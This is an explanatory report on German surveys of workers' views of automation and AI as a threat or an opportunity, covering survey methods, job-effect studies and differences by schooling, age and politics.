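# Do German workers see automation as a threat or an opportunity, and how stable are their views?

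## What is being measured, and what economists know about automation and jobs in Germany

Automation is the use of machines or software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do tasks that people did before. Economists and pollsters were asking German workers what they expected from automation well before the AI chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The answers can look contradictory, even within one survey.

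*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) reports on a survey of 2,081 Germans that the polling company YouGov ran in February and March 2019. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment in Germany, but only a little over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned that automation would make them unemployed within five years. Whether most respondents seem to fear automation therefore depends on whether the question is about the country or their own job.

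### Three kinds of concern

General concern is the belief that automation will reduce employment or raise unemployment nationwide. Personal concern is the belief that automation threatens the respondent's own job or prospects. Distributional concern is the belief that automation will help some groups of workers and harm others, for instance by favouring graduates over people without qualifications.

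A nurse may expect automation to cut jobs in offices and factories, feel that their own job is safe, and have no view about who gains. Such combinations are common. In the 2019 data, the correlation between personal concern and either general or distributional concern was below 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. General and distributional concern were more closely related, with a correlation of 0.3. Averaging the three into a single "automation anxiety" score would therefore lose most of what respondents reported.

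Many polls ask a less precise question, whether a technology is mainly a threat or mainly an opportunity. This gives one easily quoted number, but the question usually doesn't specify for whom, and people who see both have to choose one. If the pollster adds a middle answer such as "both equally", some respondents will choose it, and the shares for "threat" and "opportunity" will both shrink even though nobody has changed their mind.

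### How the question changes the answer

The term a survey uses affects which technology respondents have in mind. In 2019, YouGov first gave respondents a definition of "digitalization" that covered robotics, big data and AI, and also mentioned new internet-based business models, so they could have been thinking of a welding robot or an online shop. "AI" is narrower, but its everyday meaning has changed. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI*, analysed a 2025 survey of about 15,000 German establishments (single workplaces such as a plant, shop or office). Nearly 25 percent used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, while only about 6 percent used the older kinds that classify or predict. A worker asked about AI in 2019 and again in 2026 would probably be judging two different technologies.

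Arntz and her co-authors also set no time limit when asking about national unemployment, but asked about the respondent's own unemployment within five years. They warn that the answers are not directly comparable and that personal concern might be higher over a longer period. The different time horizons may therefore account for some of the gap between "more than half" and "a little over a quarter", but it is impossible to tell how much from these data.

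Poll results also depend on who is asked. The 2019 sample covered people aged 18 to 55 who had a job or were looking for one. A poll of all adults includes pensioners, who have no job to lose. If 60 percent of adults work, 27 percent of those workers fear for their job, and no one else does, then the share among all adults is 16 percent, even though workers' views are the same in both polls. A poll of internet users leaves out people who are offline, who may well see digital technology differently.

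### Sampling, margins of error and effect sizes

Most of the recent surveys recruit through online panels, which are groups of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. For the 2019 survey, YouGov emailed invitations to its panel members without saying what the survey was about, so people with strong views on technology could not opt in because of the topic. German participants received points worth about 1.50 euros.

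Panel members are not representative of the workforce, so researchers weight their answers. If half of all workers are over 40 but only 40 percent of the sample is, each older respondent counts 1.25 times and each younger one about 0.83 times. If 60 percent of the older respondents and 40 percent of the younger ones are worried, weighting raises the overall share from 48 to 50 percent. Weights can correct only for measured characteristics, such as age, sex or education. People who join an online panel may be more at ease with software than others of the same age and education, which could affect their views on automation in a way that weighting cannot correct.

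Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error describes how large that difference is likely to be. For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50 percent, it is about 3 percentage points either way. Friedrich and Kagerl explain that 95 percent means that if researchers ran the same survey 100 times, the intervals from about 95 of them would contain the true value.

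The difference between two polls is less certain than either poll's result alone. If one survey of 1,000 people finds 28 percent worried and the next finds 31 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. That margin assumes random sampling, which opt-in panels do not provide, so for them it is best read as a minimum.

Information experiments need another unit, the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of answers around the average. In these experiments, a random group of respondents reads a fact before answering, and a control group does not. Researchers then compare the two groups' average answers. Because the answer scales often have different numbers of steps, they divide the difference by the standard deviation to make results comparable. Suppose respondents rate future unemployment from 1 ("will fall substantially") to 5 ("will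 rise substantially"), and the standard deviation is 0.9. A drop of 0.15 standard deviations is then a real but small shift of 0.135 points, equivalent to about one respondent in seven moving down one step.

Arntz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.15 requires at least 700 respondents per group. Their German sample was split four ways, which gives about 520 people per group if the groups were equal. Estimates for Germany alone are therefore less reliable than those that pool Germans with the 3,066 Americans in the same study.

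### What would count as a stable view

People use the word "stable" for three different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Views can be stable in three senses. The national share holding a view may stay the same, which pollsters check with a repeated cross-section, asking a new sample the same question each time. Individual respondents may also give the same answer later, which only a panel study can establish, because it interviews the same people again. (An online panel is a recruitment pool, and most surveys drawn from such a pool interview each person only once.) Finally, people may keep their answer when given new information, which information experiments test.

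If 300 of 1,000 workers are worried this year and 300 are worried next year, a repeated cross-section would show perfect stability, even though 100 of the original 300 may have stopped worrying while 100 others started. Only repeated interviews with the same people would reveal this. Some of the switching would still be noise, since undecided people tick "somewhat concerned" one day and "not very concerned" another. Neither a stable total nor stable individual answers would show that workers' views resist new information. A worker may give the same answer for ten years because no one ever offered a reason to reconsider.

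### What automation has done to German jobs so far

Whether workers worry too much or too little depends on how automation affects jobs, and economists distinguish two effects. One is displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people did. The other is new demand for labour, which works against displacement. A car maker with welding robots needs fewer welders, but if its costs fall and its sales grow, it needs more technicians and buys more IT, cleaning and security services from other firms. Economists cannot tell from theory which effect is larger.

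The best-known estimates for industrial robots in Germany come from *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), in which Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues used social security records to follow 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. Comprehensive robot counts existed by industry but not by county, so they predicted each county's exposure from its mix of industries. German car making added more than 100 robots per thousand workers over the period, so a county with a fifth of its workers in car making, and no other industry that adopted robots, would have a predicted exposure of about 20 robots per thousand workers. Because a German boom could increase both robots and jobs, they relied on the part of robot growth that also occurred in the same industries in seven other European countries.

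The study found no detectable effect on total employment. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer jobs in manufacturing and about 2.0 more outside it, mostly in services that firms sell to other firms. These estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval around the gain of 2.0 includes zero. The results show no measurable loss overall, but they don't establish that every lost job was replaced elsewhere.

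The burden fell mainly on young people who had not yet started work and then found fewer openings in factories. Workers already in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant, where they moved into new and often better-paid tasks. Those who had to leave lost a good deal of income. Some people can therefore suffer serious losses even when the national total is near zero, so a worker can consistently be mildly concerned about automation in general and strongly concerned about their own situation. The study is limited as a benchmark because it compares counties, which is an imperfect guide to the national effect, and because it ends in 2014, before generative AI.

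The same discussions often cite a different measure, automatability, which is the share of a job's core tasks that existing machines or software could do. In an influential 2013 study, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assessed whole occupations and placed 47 percent of American employment at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), objected that high-risk occupations still contain many tasks that are hard to automate, so they assessed tasks instead, in 21 countries. *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, a press release from ZEW, the Mannheim economics institute behind the study, puts the share of jobs at high risk at 12 percent in Germany and Austria and 6 percent in Korea.

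Researchers in this literature typically count a job as high-risk when machines could do at least 70 percent of its tasks within ten to twenty years. The 12 percent is therefore an estimate of how many jobs could be automated, though it is easy to misread as a forecast of unemployment. It leaves out whether employers will find the machines worth buying and any new work that results. This makes it an upper bound on job losses from the technology of 2016, but it is out of date for the technology of 2026, since language models now do writing, programming and analysis that few people then thought could be automated.

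Recent German data on AI show little overall job loss so far. *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), from the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, compares occupations with high and low exposure to AI since 2022. Full-time employment grew almost 6 percentage points more in the highly exposed occupations among people aged 30 to 39, and about 5 points more among those aged 40 to 64. Among people aged 20 to 29, it fell 1.2 points more. This last relationship is not statistically significant, but it has been strengthening. The weak economy explains far more of the fall in young people's employment than AI exposure does. The clearest warning signs for the young are in manufacturing and in occupations that do not require a degree, while public debate has focused on struggling graduates.

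*Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), by the IWH, an economic research institute in Halle, reports that vacancies in 2025 had fallen more steeply in knowledge, technical and creative occupations, where AI is most relevant, than elsewhere. More software developers, especially highly qualified ones, were looking for work than in 2023. The institute could not separate the effects of AI from those of the weak economy or other structural change, and concluded that AI was more likely to transform work than to eliminate it.

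These figures describe an early stage of AI adoption. IAB reported in October 2026 that two thirds of establishments were not using AI in the second half of 2025, and that 88 percent of those saw no suitable use for it. One would expect little measured job loss at that point, whether or not AI eventually proves harmless. Estimates of later effects therefore come from projections, which rest on assumptions. Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, modelled a German economy with wider use of AI and found highly skilled jobs more affected than they had been by conventional software. That would reverse the older pattern, in which the least qualified workers were most at risk.

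### Institutions that stand between a lost task and a lost job

Several institutions make it less likely that German workers are dismissed when a machine takes over part of their job. Employees elect works councils in their own workplace. Employers must consult these councils on new technology and need their agreement to introduce systems that can monitor staff. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system may call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Collective agreements, which unions negotiate with an employer or a whole industry, set pay and sometimes rule out dismissals for a period.

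The Federal Employment Agency also subsidises training for employed people, paying part of the course fees and part of their wages during the course. In a slump, it supports short-time work, Germany's main job-retention scheme. Employers cut hours instead of staff, and the agency replaces 60 percent of the lost net pay, or 67 percent for parents.

The robot study offers some evidence that such arrangements matter. Dauth and colleagues found that displacement was concentrated in regions with weaker unions, and suggest that the cost of dismissing people encouraged employers to move workers to new tasks. The evidence on generative AI is less clear. Friedrich and Kagerl found that establishments under an industry-wide collective agreement were slightly less likely to use it, but having a works council made no significant difference. Among establishments that did use it, 27 percent offered their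 staff training in it and another 21 percent planned to.

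## What German workers say about threat and opportunity

The 2019 YouGov survey is still the most detailed record of what German workers expect from automation. Arntz and colleagues took its headline figures from the control group alone, because the other respondents had either read research findings first or answered the questions in a different order. The German control group had 536 members, so the margin of error is a little over 4 points for a share near 50 percent.

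Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Is Near, Isn't It?*, an early version of the same paper, add that the people YouGov invited matched the working-age population as a group by age, gender, education, region and household income. The figures below exclude workers over 55 because the researchers wanted people who were not close to retirement.

The table gives the main answers in percent, with the milder and the stronger version of each answer added together.

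| Question | Pessimistic answer | Middle answer | Optimistic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in Germany | will rise: 54.4 | about the same: 35.3 | will fall: 10.4 |
| Technology and human workers | replaces them: 51.0 | in between: 31.1 | supplements them: 17.9 |
| Overall prosperity | will fall: 37.1 | no change: 38.8 | will rise: 24.1 |
| Own pay | will fall: 17.2 | no change: 57.9 | will rise: 25.0 |
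| Own position | loser of digitalisation: 12.4 | neither: 56.9 | winner: 30.7 |
| Becoming unemployed within five years | concerned: 26.1 | no such option | not concerned: 73.9 |
| Digitalisation as a whole | undesirable: 32.9 | no such option | desirable: 67.1 |

Respondents were more pessimistic about the country than about themselves. More than a third expected overall prosperity to fall, but only about one in six expected to earn less. Most of the worry was also mild. On national unemployment, 44.7 percent chose "rather increase" and only 9.7 percent "substantially increase". On their own jobs, 20.7 percent were somewhat concerned and 5.4 percent fully concerned. The early version of the paper called this "automation angst", but the authors later avoided the phrase because they thought it might be too strong for what they had measured. ZEW's press release on the study, *Information Helps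 to Correct Distorted Image of Digitalisation as Job Killer*, also overstates personal worry by putting the share concerned about their own prospects at a third.

The most common concern, shared by nearly 85 percent, was that unemployment would affect social groups differently. Sixty-two percent thought that people without a high-school diploma would suffer. Only 7.5 percent thought the same of university graduates, and more than half expected graduates to benefit.

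### Fear for one's own job since ChatGPT

Newer surveys ask mostly about AI, and their results for personal concern range from about 5 percent to more than 20.

WIdO's *Pressekonferenz Fehlzeiten-Report 2025* (2025) reports the lowest figure, with about 5 percent of employees fully or somewhat worried that AI tools could replace their current job within five years. Another 23 percent were mostly not worried, and 66 percent were not worried at all. WIdO, the research institute of the AOK group of public health insurers, surveyed 2,490 employees in April 2025.

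One month later, a University of Konstanz survey found a figure four times as high, with 20 percent of employees fearing that they would lose their own job within ten years. *Konstanzer KI-Studie 2025* (Kunze, Opitz and Lauterbach, 2025) surveyed 1,024 employees online in May 2025, all of whom had taken part in the team's first survey, of 2,019 employees, in March 2024. Forty-six percent expected automation and AI to put the labour market under considerable pressure over the next ten years. Nineteen percent expected AI to have a rather negative effect on their own work, and 31 percent could not say what effect it would have.

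The gap between 5 and 20 percent in neighbouring months is a good reason not to rely much on any single figure. WIdO's shorter period, five years rather than ten, must explain some of the gap, but the 2019 survey also used five years and found 26 percent. That survey covered all digital technologies, while WIdO asked only about AI tools. It also included unemployed people, who were more concerned than others, and gave respondents no neutral option. WIdO's published shares add up to only 94 percent, so some employees must have given another answer or none. These differences would tend to lower WIdO's figure, but they seem unlikely to explain a fivefold gap, and its result remains an outlier.

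Marcinkowski, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Monitor Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft*, surveyed 1,647 people in January 2026, of whom 928 were working. Many of the workers reported little insecurity about their own job and no fundamental change in what it required of them. Worry that AI could replace or transform human work in general was much more common. On balance, the workers rated AI's effect on their own occupation as slightly more useful than harmful.

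Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, had its polling arm phone 1,003 residents aged 16 and over between mid-February and mid-March 2026. Bitkom's *3 von 10 sagen* (2026), published in May, covers the 550 who were working. Of these, 23 percent agreed that AI could largely replace their own work, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Workers who agreed aren't necessarily afraid, since they may trust their employer to keep them on. But 22 percent of workers in the survey named worry about their own job as a drawback of AI, which suggests that the two views go together for many people, though the published figures don't show how far they overlap.

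A further 22 percent told Bitkom's interviewers that their company was already cutting posts, or leaving them unfilled, because AI had taken over the tasks. This is a lot given the IAB's finding that AI has so far had little overall effect on employment. Some of these respondents may be blaming AI for posts their employer would have cut anyway in a weak economy. Economists also have trouble finding unfilled posts in employment records, though colleagues notice them easily.

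The most recent results are more worrying, but they describe particular groups and should not be generalised to German workers as a whole. TU Darmstadt's yearly *KI-Monitor* (2026), published in August, drew on a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 people. Among respondents with very good knowledge of AI, around 43 percent expected that it could soon take over their work. People who produce texts, analyses, presentations or program code were considerably more worried than those whose jobs require them to be physically present. On 1 October, RTL's *KI-Boom in Deutschland* (2026) carried the headline that every second office worker was afraid for their job. The headline does not give the question wording, and "afraid" may include people with only mild doubts. Based on the Darmstadt results, one would also expect office workers to be the most worried group.

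Excluding WIdO's result, between 20 and 26 percent of workers in the national surveys worry about their own jobs. The true figure in late 2026 may well be higher, because the last of these surveys ran in March and the Darmstadt team found more concern than a year earlier in every occupational group.

### Why workers worry more about the country than about themselves

Every German survey that asked respondents about both jobs in general and their own job found more concern about jobs in general. These views are compatible. If 1.5 million of Germany's roughly 45 million workers lost their jobs to automation and found no others, unemployment would rise sharply. People who had predicted this would be right, and so would the other 43.5 million workers, who had expected to keep their jobs.

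The personal figures are less reassuring than they look. In the Konstanz sample, 20 percent feared for their jobs. If the whole workforce resembled that sample and all those fears came true, about 9 million people would lose their jobs within ten years. A worker who felt safe but believed that 20 percent would have good reason to expect a labour market under pressure. But people can worry about losing their job without thinking it likely. Someone who puts their own risk at one in ten may be sensibly concerned, and if that estimate is right, nine out of ten such people would keep their jobs.

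So the gap alone does not prove that workers are confused or biased. There are still several possible reasons for its size.

In 2019, the question about the country had no time limit, while the question about workers' own jobs covered five years. If that difference were the main cause of the gap between the answers, the gap should have been much smaller when Kunze and colleagues used ten years for both questions. It was 26 points, compared with 28 in 2019.

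A longer time horizon probably raises personal concern. In their 2024 survey, the Konstanz researchers asked about job insecurity in general, and about 10 percent reported it. In 2025, they asked about losing one's job to AI within ten years, and the share roughly doubled. They attribute most of the increase to the change in wording. Because they changed both the period and the cause, the effect of the longer period alone is unknown.

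Although the two questions cover the same period, they aren't equally demanding. The labour market can come under pressure through falling pay or a shortage of vacancies, without anyone being dismissed, whereas the personal question is about losing a job. A worker of 58 will also probably retire before the ten years are up. Among respondents over 50, 49 percent expected pressure on the labour market and only 14 percent feared for their own job. Among those aged 35 or under, the shares were 21 and 24 percent, so there was no such gap. The younger group's figures are rough, because the overall result of 46 percent is possible only if at most about one respondent in seven was 35 or under. Even so, they suggest that approaching retirement accounts for a good part of the Konstanz gap. It can't account for the 2019 gap, because the oldest respondents then were 55 and the personal question covered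 only the next five years.

People often rate their own risks as lower than everyone else's. In Bitkom's survey, 29 percent of workers thought AI could replace their boss, but only 23 percent thought it could largely replace them. This six-point gap is much smaller than the gap in the other surveys, and some workers may have answered as they did about their boss for reasons unrelated to AI.

The 2019 survey offers better evidence. The share of respondents who expected overall prosperity to fall was 13 points higher than the share who expected it to rise. For their own pay, the share expecting a rise was almost 8 points higher than the share expecting a fall. These beliefs are hard to reconcile unless the losses fall on people outside the survey. That is conceivable, because Dauth and colleagues found that the burden of industrial robots fell mainly on young people who had not yet started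 work, whom a survey of the existing workforce largely misses. A worker who expects fewer openings for school leavers can, without contradiction, be pessimistic about the country and calm about their own job.

Two institutes have drawn opposite conclusions about whether workers are too optimistic. Arntz and colleagues compared the quarter of respondents who were worried with estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation, which the 2016 ZEW study had put at 12 percent for Germany. They concluded that people tend to overestimate their risk, since the estimates look further ahead and ignore the new work that technology creates. Schröder compared WIdO's 5 percent with an IAB analysis in which 38 percent of employees had jobs with a high potential for substitution. He saw a large gap between what AI might do and how little employees worried about it. Both comparisons set workers' worries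 against a technical measure of what machines could do. They mainly show that the technical estimates have risen a great deal, and that whether workers seem too anxious or too calm depends on the choice of survey and benchmark.

**Knowledge of one's own job.** Workers know their own tasks better than most other people's, and respondents gave rather sober answers when asked how many of their own tasks machines could do. In the 2019 control group, a third thought machines could do no more than a tenth of their tasks within the next ten years. Well under 10 percent thought machines could do 70 percent or more, which the authors consider in line with the research.

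The two kinds of concern also seem to have different roots. Germans' background, jobs and political views explained about 14 percent of the variation in personal concern but only about 7 percent of the variation in general concern. People who had experienced unemployment feared more for their own jobs. People who mistrusted the government had general concern about a third of a standard deviation higher, but mistrust had no clear relation to personal concern. These patterns would fit if people judge their own prospects by what happens at work and the country's prospects by how they think things are going overall. Kunze and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that many employees accept that the risk exists but see it as abstract. Of the explanations considered here, this one has the best support because it also accounts for the weak correlation between the two answers in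 2019.

A TU Darmstadt survey found that the better people understood AI, the more they worried about their own jobs. Peter Buxmann, the professor who led the study, took this as evidence against the common assumption that worry comes mainly from a lack of information. If he is right, some respondents in the other surveys may be calm because they know little about AI. Nearly half of WIdO's respondents knew only roughly what AI was, and 5 percent considered themselves experts. But the Darmstadt survey does not establish that knowledge causes worry, since people who write code or reports for a living are likely both to know more about AI and to be more exposed to it.

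In its press release, ZEW takes the opposite view, attributing fear partly to a lack of awareness of research. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because ZEW was referring to beliefs about total employment and cited research on earlier technologies, while Buxmann was talking about generative AI and people's own jobs. A translator could be misinformed about the effect of robots on employment in the 2000s and still understand how language models will affect their work.

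News reports could explain why general concern is high, though not why personal concern is low. Arntz and colleagues cite an analysis by Kregel and colleagues, which found that most press coverage of robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office work, was negative in the two years before the survey. People who have seen little automation in their own workplace may well take their picture of the national labour market from such articles. This evidence is circumstantial, however, because the analysis covered one technology and YouGov did not ask respondents how well informed they were. Arntz and colleagues ran a more direct test by showing research that contradicts the coverage to another part of their sample.

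### Why people who expect job losses still call AI an opportunity

Bitkom's best-known figure seems to conflict with the findings above. *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026), published in April, reports that 69 percent see AI mainly as an opportunity and 27 percent mainly as a danger. These figures come from the same telephone survey as the May results, but they cover all 1,003 residents surveyed, including pensioners, pupils and people who do not work. Bitkom's members also sell AI, so the association has an interest in good news. There is no sign that it distorted the numbers, and it also published many unflattering ones, but it chose the question.

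Including pensioners lowered the result, because only 58 percent of people over 65 saw AI mainly as an opportunity. The share among younger people must have been above 69 percent, so most working people probably saw AI that way too.

The 2019 survey shows that many German workers hold both views. In the control group, 67.1 percent called digitalisation desirable and 54.4 percent expected it to raise unemployment. Those shares add up to 121.5 percent, so at least 21.5 percent of respondents must have given both answers.

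One reason is that the question is about AI as a whole, and employment is only one of the things people weigh. When Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, presented the results, he pointed to medicine, education and research. The slides for the same survey (Bitkom, 2026) list nine worries that respondents could choose from, none of which concerned unemployment. The most common were false information and a lack of rules, at 50 percent each. In a separate question about the drawbacks of AI in their jobs, 22 percent of workers said they feared for their own job. Far more cited unclear responsibility for errors (62 percent), unclear use of data (59 percent) and less human contact (55 percent).

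People may also expect the losses to fall on others. In 2019, 30.7 percent of the control group saw themselves as winners of digitalisation, two and a half times the share who saw themselves as losers. People who see themselves as winners can regard AI as an opportunity for themselves and a problem for the country.

Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, said in May that an ageing population would leave Germany with more work than workers, and that AI was part of the answer. People who accept this argument can be relaxed about machines taking over jobs that nobody would fill. But it does not explain why the majority in 2019 expected unemployment to rise, since that is not what happens when workers are scarce.

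The answer options also affect the results. Bitkom's respondents had to say whether AI was mainly an opportunity or a threat, and only 4 percent gave neither answer. When YouGov asked people whether they were winners or losers of digitalisation and offered "neither" as an option, 56.9 percent chose it. Many of the 69 percent who called AI an opportunity may therefore have had mixed feelings and leaned only slightly towards the positive.

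People who see AI as an opportunity can also have serious fears about it. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), published on 10 November, reports that a majority still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, but nearly half feared that it could wipe out humanity, and 92 percent wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems. Calling AI an opportunity is therefore no guide to whether people fear losing their jobs.

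Workers are much more divided about AI in their own work. In Bitkom's spring survey, 49 percent of workers would have liked an AI assistant, while 45 percent rejected AI support in their job. In the Konstanz survey, 43 percent of employees in office and knowledge work expected AI to have positive effects on their work, compared with 24 percent of those in production and manual jobs. In January 2026, Marcinkowski and colleagues found broad support for state intervention to deal with AI's effects on the labour market, even though workers rated the effects on their own occupation as mildly positive. Much of the German workforce seems willing to use AI but also seems to want protection from it.

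## Which workers expect to lose and which expect to gain

German workers differ a good deal in what they expect from automation, and the groups most hopeful about AI are not always the least afraid of it. A simple comparison of the shares of office and manual workers who are worried can't show whether the worry is linked to occupation, schooling or pay, because office workers also tend to have more schooling and higher pay. Researchers use regressions with controls to try to separate these characteristics.

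### Reading a regression with controls

Arntz and colleagues ran regressions on their 2019 survey, modeling a respondent's level of concern as a sum of contributions from age, schooling, job, political views and other characteristics. They estimated the contributions that best fit people's answers. Each contribution, called a coefficient, is the predicted difference in concern between two people who differ in one characteristic but are alike in all the others.

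The table gives selected coefficients for Germany in standard deviations, with the comparison group in brackets. A positive number means more concern. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a coefficient that large less than one time in twenty.

| Characteristic | General concern | Personal concern | Distributional concern |
|---|---|---|---|
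| Has a job (unemployed and looking) | **−0.27** | **−0.48** | 0.00 |
| Has ever been unemployed (never) | −0.01 | **0.18** | 0.05 |
| Least schooling (middle group) | −0.03 | **0.15** | −0.05 |
| University degree (middle group) | −0.10 | **−0.13** | 0.09 |
| Lives with a partner (does not) | −0.01 | **−0.20** | −0.09 |
| Only routine tasks (none) | **0.19** | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Only computer-based tasks (none) | **−0.18** | 0.15 | 0.00 |
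| Job has become more demanding (no change) | 0.06 | −0.05 | **0.14** |
| Sceptical of free markets (moderate view) | 0.02 | −0.10 | **0.20** |
| Mistrusts the government (moderate trust) | **0.34** | −0.05 | **0.29** |

These differences are modest. Respondents rated their personal concern on a four-step scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 steps. The coefficient of 0.18 for past unemployment is therefore about 0.16 steps, as if one in six people who had been unemployed answered one step more worried. The model explains personal concern best but still leaves most of the variation unexplained, so two workers with the same schooling, job and politics will often disagree.

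The coefficients don't establish causes, and Arntz and colleagues don't claim they do. People who mistrust the government are more likely to expect rising unemployment, but someone who expects mass unemployment may also lose trust in a government that seems unprepared for it. Something outside the model, such as a declining local economy, could also cause both attitudes. A gloomy temperament probably doesn't account for much. If gloomy people chose the worried answer to every question, general and personal concern would rise and fall together, but their correlation is below 0.1.

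Controlling for people's jobs may also lead the model to understate how much schooling matters overall. Schooling affects which jobs people get, and those jobs affect how secure they feel, but comparing people with similar jobs leaves out this effect.

The full German table has 81 coefficients, covering 27 characteristics and three kinds of concern. If none of the characteristics mattered, about four coefficients would still pass the 5 percent significance test by chance. Fourteen pass, so most of them probably reflect real differences, but a few of the weaker ones may be flukes.

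### Unemployment, schooling and fear for one's own job

Personal concern is mainly associated with a person's position in the labour market. People with a job were almost half a standard deviation less concerned than people looking for one, though this estimate rests on only about 70 unemployed respondents. The coefficient for past unemployment is smaller but more reliable, because half the sample had been unemployed before.

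Workers in the least educated quarter of the sample were also 0.28 standard deviations more concerned about their own jobs than university graduates were. Differences by schooling in general and distributional concern were not statistically significant.

Workers living with a partner reported less personal concern, while concern rose slightly with each additional household member. This suggests that the answers reflect how hard losing a job would be as well as how likely workers think it is, since a partner's income makes a job loss easier to bear and having more people to support makes it harder.

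Arntz and colleagues report that job characteristics are related to personal concern, but in Germany the relation is mostly with whether people have a job or have ever lost one. The shares of routine and manual tasks in Germans' work had no clear relation to their fear for their own jobs. The relation with routine tasks was clearer in the US, and Arntz and colleagues suggest that labour market institutions might explain such differences. Germans who do routine work may expect their employer to find them something else to do.

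In 2019, people who did all their tasks on a computer were less worried about the country than people who did none on a computer. They were somewhat more worried about themselves, but that difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

### Mistrust and fear for other people

Political attitudes are associated with concern about the country and about inequality, but hardly at all with concern about one's own job. Half of the German sample mistrusted the government. They were more concerned about national unemployment than people with moderate trust, and 0.29 standard deviations more concerned that some groups would suffer more than others. People with high trust did not differ from those with moderate trust.

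People sceptical of free markets scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on distributional concern. Someone who thinks markets treat people unfairly will probably expect the same of technology that companies introduce for profit. People whose own jobs had become more demanding in the previous three years also expected more inequality, perhaps because they had seen colleagues struggle to keep up.

Germans who placed themselves on the left and on the right did not clearly differ on any of the three concerns, unlike respondents in the US. Party preference may still matter for attitudes to AI. University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI* reports that, in a YouGov survey of 1,057 German adults, voters of the centre-right CDU/CSU were more likely to see AI as a job opportunity. But people can see an opportunity and still be worried, and voters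 of different parties also differ in age, income and occupation.

### Office and manual workers since ChatGPT

Kunze and colleagues asked about hope and fear separately in their May 2025 Konstanz survey, and the answers followed different patterns. The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed.

| Group | Uses AI at work | Positive about AI at work | Willing to train in AI | Fears for own job |
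|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and manual work | 21 | 24 | 37 | 19 |
| Office and knowledge work | 45 | 43 | 54 | 21 |
| Low schooling | 15 | 19 | 28 | 19 |
| Medium schooling | 32 | 31 | 45 | 19 |
| University degree | 51 | 49 | 61 | 21 |

Graduates were two and a half times as likely as the least educated workers to be positive about AI, but the two groups were almost equally likely to fear for their jobs. The sample had about 630 office workers and 290 manual workers, so the margin of error on the difference between them is more than 5 points. Chance could easily explain the 2-point gap in fear, but not the 19-point gap in positive expectations.

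These are raw comparisons. Most graduates do office work, so the gap by schooling and the gap by type of work partly overlap, and only a regression could show which matters more. Positive expectations also rise with AI use in every row, but this may be because using AI makes people like it or because people who already like it are more likely to use it.

Workers who are equally afraid may have different reasons. An office worker may worry about software that already drafts their reports, while a factory worker may worry about falling behind as employers train other people first. Kunze and colleagues are mainly concerned about workers falling behind, and warn that gaps in use and training could cut some groups off from technological progress.

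In 2019, graduates were less worried about their own jobs than other workers were. In 2025, the Konstanz survey found that graduates were no less worried than others. The surveys used different questions, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it fits the change in technology, because generative AI can do much of the desk work of graduates that industrial robots could not.

A survey of 1,987 working people in June 2025, only a month later, suggests the opposite. Lünich, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz. Nutzung und Bewertung von KI am Arbeitsplatz*, grouped respondents by the sociologist Daniel Oesch's occupational classes, which depend on qualifications and on whether the work is mainly technical, organisational or with people. Highly qualified and technical groups reported fewer worries about being replaced. Less qualified groups, and those whose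 work is organisational or with people, worried more often about data protection, social contact and whether human work in general was replaceable. That last worry is closer to general concern than to fear for one's own job, which may explain part of the disagreement with the Konstanz results.

### Age

In the Konstanz survey, workers aged 36 to 50 were about as worried about their own jobs as younger workers, at 26 percent. Only those over 50 were much less worried about their own jobs, though they worried most about the labour market as a whole. This late drop is consistent with the idea that approaching retirement reduces the fear. It also fits the 2019 data, in which Arntz and colleagues found no significant differences by age among Germans between 18 and 55.

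More recent surveys suggest that the youngest workers are now the most worried. In the August 2026 AI Monitor from TU Darmstadt, younger people were more concerned than older ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Warum die Generation Z den industriellen Wandel anders erlebt*, reports that 37 percent of industrial workers under 30 feared that AI would replace them within ten years, compared with a quarter of all the industrial workers surveyed. Fiedler names neither the pollster nor the sample size, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

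Young industrial workers were also more likely to report that current changes had already increased their mental or physical strain. Respondents of all ages blamed strain mainly on cost-cutting programmes, unfilled posts and frequent restructuring. Some of what young workers report as fear of AI may be a reaction to a weak economy in which firms are hiring fewer beginners.

### Does understanding AI make people more afraid?

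In the 2019 survey, reading a research finding somewhat reduced concern about national unemployment among Germans and Americans taken together. This is consistent with the common view that people fear automation because they know little about it. But the survey can't show whether people who were already well informed worried less, because Arntz and colleagues chose not to ask respondents how well informed they were. They thought the answers would be subjective and might depend on how worried people were.

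Schooling is a poor measure of what workers know about automation. The least educated workers were the most worried about their own jobs in 2019, which could reflect ignorance, but they did the kind of work that earlier technology threatened most, so they may have been right to worry. They were also no more worried than others about national unemployment, where one would expect misinformation to have the largest effect.

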